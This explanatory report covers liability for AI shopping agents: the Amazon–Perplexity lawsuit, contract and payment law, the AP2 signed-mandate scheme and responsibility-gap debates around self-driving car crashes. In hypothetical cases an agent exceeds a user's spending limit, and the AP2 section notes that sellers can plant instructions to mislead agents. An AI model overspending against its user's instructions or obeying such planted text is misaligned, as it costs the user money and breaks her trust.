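According to Cooley, the court distinguished the two cases because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The 2016 judges had also focused on whether Facebook had authorised the access, and had largely assumed that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook. In the bank example, the friend with the shotgun has plainly entered the building. The 2026 judges thought the customer, rather than Perplexity, was the one accessing the site.

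The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. A lower court had found that this was not access, because the extension did not contact Meta's servers. The judges accepted that Comet's Assistant does more than collect data, but Perplexity's servers, like the extension, did not communicate directly with the website.

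*Power Ventures* therefore remains the law in the western states. If a later court finds that an AI company entered a website itself, a letter telling it to stay out could still be decisive. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the March injunction a "shockingly poor effort", but he concedes that the appeal did not bring the outright reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for (McCarthy, 2026, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

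### What the customer may have agreed to

The August decision is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, so the judges only estimated who was likely to win on the evidence so far. It covers two anti-hacking laws, and the judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open claims in tort, the branch of law that includes trespass and negligence, and the possibility of a different result for agents that act more independently or communicate more directly with a website.

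Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, as LinkedIn did against hiQ, a data company that collected public profiles. LinkedIn accused hiQ of hacking, and hiQ won an important appeal on that issue in 2022. But Ropes & Gray note that the trial court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

HiQ had broken its own agreement, whereas Amazon's agreement is with its customers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's rules on agents address the users who deploy them, not companies like Perplexity that supply them. It argues that if anyone has broken those rules, the customers have.

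So being the one who "accessed" Amazon could leave the user worse off. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments at the end of McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He worries that if courts enforce every such ban, ordinary people risk legal trouble unless they check the rules of each site they visit. But he also notes that Amazon stated its wishes very clearly, and that websites need a way to keep out hostile software.

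Amazon probably doesn't want to sue people for buying kettles from it. It could more easily suspend their accounts or block their software.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the August decision left deep uncertainty about when an agent's operator is accountable for what the agent does. In its brief, summarised in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group also accused the judges of overlooking evidence of how much Perplexity controls the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit still left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

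### Amazon tries again

Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

An Amazon spokesperson compared such services to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. A delivery app typically lists the restaurant and takes its orders. Amazon's own Buy for Me did something close to this with retailers who had never agreed to it. Comet is more like a customer's assistant ordering a meal at the restaurant. Restaurants can refuse to serve assistants, but most would need a better reason than that the assistant didn't look at their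 advertising.

Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use login details kept in secure storage without seeing them.

On 21 September, the day after the block began, Amazon filed a revised complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that it accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what the company's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers did contact its store directly, the August decision will lose its main factual basis.

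Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the trial judge indicated at a November hearing that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. The August reasoning would not obviously protect the company from that claim, because an employee who enters Amazon's store for Perplexity's purposes isn't a customer shopping with a tool.

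By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the revised suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). How those versions communicate with Amazon will presumably matter a lot.

### Who makes the contract

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person was aware of what it did or reviewed the terms. The act calls such software an *electronic agent* but doesn't treat it as an agent in the legal sense.

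The Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to its official commentary, when a business's computer automatically orders goods based on stock levels, the order is the business's own, just as if an employee had typed it. By the same reasoning, an order that Comet places at a user's request is the user's.

The Act's commentary says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. But it also says that AI might one day let programs learn and change their own instructions, and it leaves courts free to interpret the Act accordingly.

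Another rule lets you cancel a mistaken order, such as 11 kettles when you meant to order one, if the website gave you no chance to prevent or correct the error. You must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them.

This rule probably won't help much when a shopping agent makes the mistake. It covers an error that a person makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as the shop's ordering system. If you asked for one kettle and your own software ordered 11, it is doubtful that you made an error. And if the shop displayed the order for checking, it did provide a chance to correct the mistake, even though only your software was there to use it.

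The general law of mistake then applies. If the seller didn't share the buyer's mistake, the buyer can usually escape the contract only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, the seller caused it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A seller might suspect a mistake if a household ordered 11 kettles, but wouldn't if it ordered one expensive kettle.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that countries can enact. If the parties have agreed on how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. If a shopper buys a kettle through Perplexity, that person would be the shopper, even though Perplexity runs much of the system.

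The Model Law also bars the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The second condition protects an honest shop that can't know what the user told the software.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

It is hard to establish what a company "knows" when software trades on both sides, a problem Singapore's highest court faced in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

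Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. One of B2C2's founders had written the program to offer to sell the currency ether at 10 bitcoin per ether if the exchange had too few orders to calculate a sensible price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems removed most of the usual orders from its exchange. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether for them at whatever price was available. The only offers left were from B2C2, which sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

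Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known it. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when its software made the trades, so the court considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the software and at any later point before the trades. It asked whether he had realised that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and had set out to profit from the mistake. The judges found that he hadn't, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

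One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach seems better at undoing absurd bargains. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed deal will last, but it lets a company keep an enormous windfall because no person was watching the trades as they happened.

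The majority's test depends on the kind of software. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output, so its programmer's intentions were a fair guide to its behaviour. The trial judge had compared such programs to a kitchen blender, and did not decide how the law should treat a computer with something like a mind of its own.

A shopping agent built on a language model fits this test poorly, because the developer who trained the model knew nothing about the particular purchase and the user who wanted it did no programming. Sometimes the user's knowledge would be the obvious thing to consider. Suppose someone tells an agent to search for televisions that shops have mispriced and to buy as many as possible. The developer may know nothing about the plan, but the user knows that it works only on sellers who have made an error.

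### Told to spend $50, it spends $80

Lawyers have proposed treating software that makes contracts as a tool, a legal agent or a legal person. To see what each implies, suppose a user tells a shopping bot to buy a kettle for under $50. It buys one for $80 using the card saved in her account, and she learns of it when the kettle arrives.

If the software is a *tool*, she placed the order herself. The shop received an order from her account and had no way to know about the limit, so she owes $80. The electronic-agent statutes and the UNCITRAL Model Law point to this answer, and it resembles the reasoning in the Comet case. If the shop knew that she had meant to spend less, the law of mistake would probably release her.

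If the software is a *legal agent*, it had actual authority to spend less than $50, so the $80 order exceeded that authority. The shop could still hold her to the order if she had given the software apparent authority by leading the shop to believe that the software was allowed to buy the kettle. Apparent authority is hard to apply to Comet, because the shop thinks it is dealing with the customer in person and has no beliefs about an agent. A court would probably still hold her to the order, since she let the software use her account.

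The agency theory becomes more useful if the software identifies itself and sends the shop its spending limit. A shop that accepted an $80 order for a kettle from an agent with a stated limit of $50 couldn't reasonably claim to have believed the agent had authority. But if the customer kept the kettle, she would normally *ratify* the whole deal, or approve it afterwards, so she couldn't pay only $50.

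If the software is a *legal person*, it can itself be a party to the case. A human agent who exceeds his authority normally has to compensate an outsider who relied on that authority. Software with legal personality could likewise have to compensate the shop, provided it had money.

| Theory | The shop didn't know the limit | The shop knew the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user owes $80 | The user can probably cancel because of the mistake |
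| Legal agent | The user probably owes $80 | The user owes nothing unless she keeps the kettle |
| Legal person | The user probably owes $80. If she doesn't, the software must compensate the shop | The user owes nothing unless she keeps the kettle |

In the ordinary case, where the shop knows nothing about the limit, the theories differ less than the arguments about them might suggest.

The legal scholars Daniel Seng and Tan Cheng Han argue against both the agency and the personhood theories in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (2021). One difficulty with the agency theory is that software can't be held liable for breaching an agent's duties. If the user isn't bound by the $80 order, the shop could claim its loss from a human assistant who placed it, but if software placed it, the shop would have nobody to claim from unless the law made the provider pay.

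Making software a legal person would fill that gap only formally, because software has no money unless people give it some. If the provider has to fund it, a court could instead hold the provider liable directly. And if the provider funds it with only $20, the software couldn't pay a larger judgment, and the provider would have less reason to prevent the next mistake.

Some arguments for AI personhood have little to do with debts. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, in the Yale Law Journal, suggests that advanced AI might come to deserve some of the ethical consideration that people have mostly reserved for humans. Even if that is right, it wouldn't settle who should pay when software buys a kettle. A dog, for example, deserves protection even though it can't manage a bank account.

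Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the tool theory can bind people to contracts they neither wanted nor could have foreseen. Someone who misuses a hammer can usually see what went wrong, but the kettle buyer set a clear limit and had no way of knowing that the software would ignore it. Chopra and White preferred a form of agency, partly because a principal would then be responsible only for what the agent had authority to do.

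Their objection is strong, but it applies less to the dispute between the user and the shop. The shop was even less able than the user to foresee the mistake, and it had no part in choosing the software. If every customer could cancel an order by producing a private instruction to a program, shops would have good reason to refuse all orders from programs.

This argument is much stronger between the user and the provider, because the provider can easily block a payment above the limit, while the user can't inspect or repair the agent. So if the $80 order counts as the user's act, the shop can hold her to it, but it doesn't follow that she should ultimately pay the extra $30.

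## Who pays when a shopping agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy running shoes for no more than $80, and it orders a $120 pair with the card saved in her account. The shop sends the charge through the card network to the bank that issued her card (the *card issuer*). The issuer approves the charge and pays the shop's bank, and $120 appears on her statement. The agent's provider may never handle the money, even though its agent chose the shoes.

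The loss therefore starts with the user. She has four ways to try to move it to somebody else.

| Route | What she gets back if it works | Who then bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return the shoes | $120, perhaps less postage | The shop, for handling |
| Dispute the card payment | Usually $120 | The issuer, or the shop if the issuer recovers the money |
| Claim against the provider | Perhaps the extra $40 | The provider |
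| Claim against the shop | Depends on what the shop did wrong | The shop |

Each route has its own test, so a bank can be right to refuse a refund even if the provider ought to pay.

### Sending the shoes back

In the EU and the UK, people who buy most kinds of goods online can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the buyer may have to pay the return postage. US federal law gives no such general right for online orders, so an American buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

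Returning the item is probably the best option for most wrong purchases. If the postage is $9, a return reduces a $40 overspend to a $9 loss, and the user doesn't have to prove that the agent made a mistake. But there are many things that shops don't have to take back, such as fresh food and concert tickets.

The shop may use its own AI agent to handle the return. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, says in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop can't refuse a valid refund because its software misread the returns policy.

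But returns cost the provider nothing. The user pays the postage and the shop inspects and restocks the shoes, so the provider, which could have enforced the $80 limit, has little financial reason to enforce limits better next time.

### Whether the payment was authorised

The law mostly protects people against payments they didn't authorise. This is a narrower category than payments they didn't want, which people often assume a bank must refund.

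For US debit cards, a federal rule called Regulation E defines an unauthorised payment. Under the text in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, someone other than the consumer must have initiated the payment without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it.

The $120 payment could fail every part of this test. If the software is the user's tool, as the appeals court thought in the Comet case, she initiated the payment herself. She could reply that the provider initiated it, because its servers chose each click, and that she had authorized it to spend no more than $80. But she received the shoes, which are a benefit at least until she returns them.

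The rule also excludes payments by anyone to whom the consumer gave an *access device*, unless she has told the bank that this person's payments are no longer authorised. Access devices include debit cards, PINs and other means that a consumer may use to start a transfer, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. Card details saved for an agent probably count as an access device.

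The bureau's commentary also covers a cardholder who lends her card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than agreed. She is fully liable unless she had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. By analogy, a cardholder who tells her agent to spend no more than $80 would still be fully liable if it spends more, because she hadn't told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments.

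This definition is older than today's shopping agents, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) contains the same test. It fits some newer arrangements badly. For example, if a bank issues a payment credential that only the agent can use, it is less clear that the consumer has given anyone her own access device.

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The user will find it harder to argue that she gave no apparent authority, because she gave the agent her card and neither the shop nor the issuer knew about the $80 limit.

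Under EU and UK law, liability for a payment depends on whether the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. If the bank claims she did, it has to prove it, and a record that somebody used her card isn't necessarily enough.

If her banking app showed a $120 payment and she approved it with a fingerprint, she consented to it in this sense, even if she didn't read the price or want the shoes. If the agent used a saved card and the bank didn't ask her to approve the payment, the bank would have to argue that switching on the agent counted as consent to whatever it bought.

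Another European rule may suit the user better. It gives her eight weeks to request a refund of a payment initiated by the shop, including a card payment, if her authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. A user who authorised "up to $80" could argue that she couldn't reasonably have expected a $120 charge. The bank could reply that the agent accepted an exact price at the checkout. The answer depends on whether the relevant authorisation is the one she gave the agent or the one the agent gave the shop.

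If a criminal instead took over her account and used the agent to buy the shoes, the payment would normally be unauthorised, because she gave the criminal no authority. But if a dishonest seller tricked her agent into overspending, the bank would see the same saved card and the same agent as in an ordinary mistake.

### When the shop is at fault

US credit card law also lets cardholders challenge a charge they authorised if the shop didn't deliver the goods as agreed. They can also refuse to pay the card issuer because of some claims against the shop, generally for purchases over $50 made in their own state or within 100 miles of home.

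The $120 price is high enough, but the user also needs a claim against the shop. She has one if the shop sent the wrong size, but probably not if it sent the pair the agent ordered, because a shop that didn't know about the limit can usually hold her to the contract.

In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card issuer share the shop's liability for a broken contract or a false description. It applies only to items costing more than £100, so the $120 pair would fall just short at recent exchange rates. It too requires the shop to have done something wrong.

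Sometimes the shop is partly to blame for an overspend. Suppose it advertised the shoes at $79 and added a compulsory $41 charge at the checkout. According to the CMA, UK law requires prices in marketing to include all unavoidable charges. The agent should still have stopped at $80, but it would be fair to make a claim against the shop.

Card networks run their own dispute process, called a *chargeback*. The card issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank, which normally takes it from the shop. If the user won a chargeback and kept the shoes, an honest shop would lose both the shoes and the $120.

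### What the provider promises

The provider knew about the $80 limit and could have enforced it, but its terms of service may leave the user with little.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied their consumer services "as is". OpenAI capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's cap was the same, except that it counted only six months of payments. Google promised US users reasonable skill and care in its general terms, and capped its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees. These caps applied to each service as a whole, and none was a promise to refund mistaken purchases.

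Any of these caps would cover the extra $40, though hardly anyone would go to court over that amount. It would be harder for the user to show that the provider broke a promise, because a service supplied "as is" comes with very few. Google promises skill and care, which gives her a stronger basis for a claim. She must also show that she lost something, and the provider could answer that she has shoes worth $120.

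UK law is more helpful to someone who pays for the agent. A company supplying a paid service must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove that duty in its terms. Ignoring a clear $80 limit looks like a good example of failing to meet that duty.

The CMA takes a similar view in its guidance. One of its examples is a company whose AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA says the results should match the customer's criteria, and the company should act quickly if the agent keeps offering deals that don't. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. A company is unlikely to be fined over one pair of shoes, but it might be if its product regularly ignored spending limits.

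The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published on the same day, describes a hypothetical service even closer to this one, which negotiates, switches suppliers and buys things within limits the user has set. Its suggested safeguards include compulsory confirmation for high-risk actions and "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions", as happened with the $120 order. But the CMA offers the list as an illustration and doesn't say who should be liable or how the user would collect.

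The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. By default, the rules treat an assistant's actions as the consumer's own, but they also give the assistant's supplier duties about how it designs the assistant. This would let an honest shop keep the $120 and still put pressure on the supplier, but the rules have no legal force until lawmakers adopt them.

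### Signing an $80 limit

The user's main difficulty with the bank is that it didn't know about her limit. New payment schemes are meant to solve this by recording the limit so that payment companies can check it before releasing any money.

Google announced one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login, as Nawrocki (2026) reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. AP2 relies on *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. Anyone who checks the signature can tell which key made it and whether the text has changed since.

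A purchase involves two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the shop. A *payment mandate* covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each is *open* while it only sets limits and *closed* once it refers to a particular basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps for a purchase that the agent completes while the user is away:

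1. The user asks for running shoes under $80. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, listing acceptable shoes and shops, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of $80.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows her both mandates. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain a key that ties them to this agent, so a thief can't use them with another one.
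3. She leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of what is in it and what it costs, which is $120.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the *credential provider*, the company that supplies her card details.
5. The credential provider's software compares $120 with $80. The payment breaks the limit, so the credential provider returns an error and doesn't release the card details.

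If the agent finds a pair for $75, the credential provider issues a token, a temporary stand-in for the card number. The shop checks that the shoes and the shop itself are on the user's list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and both the shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

The limit applies to the whole payment, so a $78 pair with $9 delivery would fail too. The shop or the credential provider can also ask the user to come back and approve the actual basket. If she then approves $120, her new signature replaces the old limit.

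This protects her much better than an instruction in a chat. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop sellers from planting instructions that mislead an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A tricked agent can still buy bad shoes, but it shouldn't be able to pay $120 for them.

An agent could still exceed the limit by placing two $60 orders, each of which is under it. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the agent has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. It also allows payment companies to refuse overlapping orders, but doesn't require them to. Some users overspent in much the same way in the Kasbah trial.

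A mix-up over units could be worse. According to the documentation, software should write the maximum in cents, but the example for this rule gives $100.50 as "100.50". If one company's software wrote $80 as 8000 and another company's software read that as dollars, the limit would be $8,000.

### What the record proves

Suppose a faulty check lets the $120 payment through, and the user complains. The mandates and receipts show that someone set a maximum of $80 and that the payment exceeded it. They are far better evidence than her memory of what she typed. They could also help the shop by showing that its own checks found nothing wrong.

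The shop may never have seen the limit, because AP2 sends spending limits to the payment companies and gives the shop only what it needs to check the goods. This protects the user's privacy and keeps the shop from raising its price to the $80 limit. But it also means she probably can't argue that the shop knew her limit, unless a court decides that the shop knew whatever its payment processor knew.

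A mandate proves less about what she wanted. The agent drafts it, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should turn her words into limits. If she typed $80 and the agent wrote $180, she might confirm the limit without noticing the error. The $120 payment would then pass every check, and the signed record would support the provider. This risk is realistic, since people approved many unrequested actions in Yan's experiment.

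In one version of the scheme, the provider signs the record for the user, so her own key may not appear on it. The other companies trust the provider because it is on an approved list. The signature proves only that the provider vouched for her consent, which is weaker evidence if her dispute is with the provider.

A signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. A $75 pair satisfies the mandate even if another shop on her list had the same pair for $60. An earlier version of AP2 had users sign a plain-language description, such as a request for concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000. The current version uses lists and numbers, which ordinary code can check more dependably, but "close to the stage" is hard to express as a list.

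AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* says companies can use these records as evidence, but leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. The earlier version also compared two wrong purchases. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the basket, her signature shows that she accepted the blue pair. If the agent buys the wrong item or exceeds the budget without her approval, the records show that the purchase didn't match her instructions. AP2 describes its table of such cases as a guide, because each payment network writes its own liability rules.

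That version was also meant to place accountability on "a real-world entity (user, merchant or issuer)" in most cases. The list omits the company that runs the agent. The protocol assigned responsibility to "an AI Agent" only when the agent got a crucial decision wrong, but software can't pay a refund. If the agent ignores a limit that the user signed, the company that runs it is the obvious party to pay.

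### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks have their own schemes, and Visa's does much of the checking in the network itself. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the user sets a rule, such as a maximum price for a pair of shoes, and the network compares each purchase with it in real time. The agent gets a token made for it alone, and the user confirms her instruction with a passkey.

According to Visa's developer notes, the agent can then enter the payment details in a shop's ordinary guest checkout. Under AP2, the shop must sign the basket and check the mandate, or pay someone to do it. Visa's approach should therefore be easier to use in shops that have done nothing to support it. But an ordinary card payment gives the network the price and the shop, and usually not the colour of the shoes, so Visa may be able to stop a $120 order more easily than an order for the wrong pair.

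Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, confirms who authorised the agent and records that person's instructions and the agent's dealings with the shop. Everyone in a dispute can then consult the same record, though each company sees only the parts it needs, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent, co-developed with Google* reports that Mastercard has published the specification and will later release tools to connect it to Agent Pay, its payment service for agents. Verifiable Intent has also gone to the FIDO Alliance, so the two records may become more alike.

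The networks' binding rules differ more. Visa released a framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that Visa's rules now require identity checks and the special token for agents' purchases. As of April 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents, so anyone with a dispute had to reason from the rules for saved cards and ordinary purchases.

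Even Visa's rules may not settle who pays for the agent's mistake. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, reports that Visa's rules require cardholders to acknowledge responsibility, and that neither network's public dispute guides have a category for agents' errors. If so, an issuer might have to treat the $120 order as either fraud or the shop's fault, though it was neither. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* also describes the split of liability between shop, issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond simple fraud. Worldpay processes payments for shops, so it has an interest in how the networks settle this.

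In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, a Visa executive asked how a dispute would work if a customer requested a blue bag and the agent bought a black one. A price limit wouldn't help the customer. If her signed instruction specified the colour, she could at least prove the mistake. If it specified only a bag and a maximum price, the black bag would meet its terms, and she would probably have to return it or keep it.

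## Who is blamed and who is liable when a robot and a distant person err

A shopper who receives the wrong bag can usually send it back. If the Waymo car in Austin had hit a child as it passed the school bus, somebody would have had to pay for her treatment. People would also have looked for someone to blame, perhaps the worker in Michigan who wrongly answered "No", or Waymo, which let the car proceed on one person's answer.

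### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly answer. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do about them.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
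3. People often can't supervise such a machine either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
4. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

He concludes that some machines will do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias imagines a technician steering a Mars rover from Earth during a sandstorm. The rover falls into a hole, and nobody is to blame because the technician had too little control. Matthias then supposes that the rover steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician can reply that he didn't command it to drive there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

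The argument fits today's robotaxis less well. Matthias mainly discusses machines that keep learning while in use, whereas Waymo changes its cars' behavior through software releases, which its engineers can test first. They can't test every situation on the road, but they can estimate how often the cars will make mistakes.

Matthias doesn't think such estimates help, because even if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, there is no guarantee that a particular one will. But a company with a large fleet doesn't need a guarantee about a particular car. According to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee in February 2026 that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If there were 5,000 encounters a week and a car illegally passed the bus in one of every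 10,000, Waymo couldn't predict which bus it would be, but it could expect this to happen about once every two weeks and decide whether that was acceptable.

Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility mostly as one subject, although the law often makes people pay for things they couldn't control. Asaro gives the example of a tiger's keeper, who must pay if the animal escapes and injures someone. So even if Matthias is right, the gap would be in blame, and victims could still be compensated.

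### Sharing responsibility, accepting it, or choosing to take the risk

When several people each controlled part of what went wrong, each may deserve part of the blame, but they may all blame one another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. *Joint and several liability* addresses it in court by letting the victim claim the whole amount from any one liable party, usually the richest. Asaro thinks this works well when one of those parties is a large company, but he expects manufacturers to respond by preventing users from modifying their products, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers.

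Someone can also accept responsibility beforehand. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Robert Sparrow and Matthias as leading believers in the gap, and Sparrow made an argument similar to Matthias's about autonomous weapons. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied in 2015 that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever such a weapon did. That year Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Such a promise settles who will pay and explain, but it can't make an executive guilty of something he couldn't prevent.

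AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that nobody complained of a responsibility gap when elevators stopped having human operators. Responsibility passed to the manufacturer for a bad design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. The example shows that people can still be to blame for what a machine does after it loses its operator, though it doesn't refute Matthias, because those elevators didn't learn.

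Johnson and Noorman reply that people are responsible for choosing to release an unpredictable machine, which seems the strongest reply in the Austin case. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might have to answer for selling a risky elevator without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, whereas in Austin it was close to the main one. Koopman reports that the school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He adds that the company could instead have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the online tracking of the buses to avoid them.

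Waymo's managers knew about the earlier violations and could have stopped the cars, so by Matthias's test they were responsible for continuing to take that risk. They are less clearly to blame for what happened on 12 January, because the worker's wrong answer was a different fault from the one they knew about.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest operator is blamed, which protects the technology's reputation.

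One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the blockages that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

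Aviation rules can produce the same result on paper. In the United States the pilot is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much the autopilot flies it. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then takes over and fails, the failure is officially the pilot's alone.

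Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except their patients' pain. By the time the press learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. The press blamed the computer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and it looks as though they could have prevented it.

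### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Television stations repeatedly showed video of her looking down just before the impact. Tempe's police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but didn't rule out charges against Vasquez.

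The NTSB later found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept changing its classification of her, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that this braking would have stopped the car in time.

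In its final report of November 2019, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash. It recorded its drivers at work but rarely reviewed the footage.

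Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor decided that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Only Vasquez, the safety driver, was convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez's conviction partly fits Elish's concept, though Elish wrote before it. Uber had given Vasquez the kind of job Bainbridge warned about, watching a machine that rarely needs help, and had then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. But Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, because she had a brake pedal and instructions to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She could have deserved her conviction even if Uber's managers deserved more blame than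 they got.

### One wrong answer

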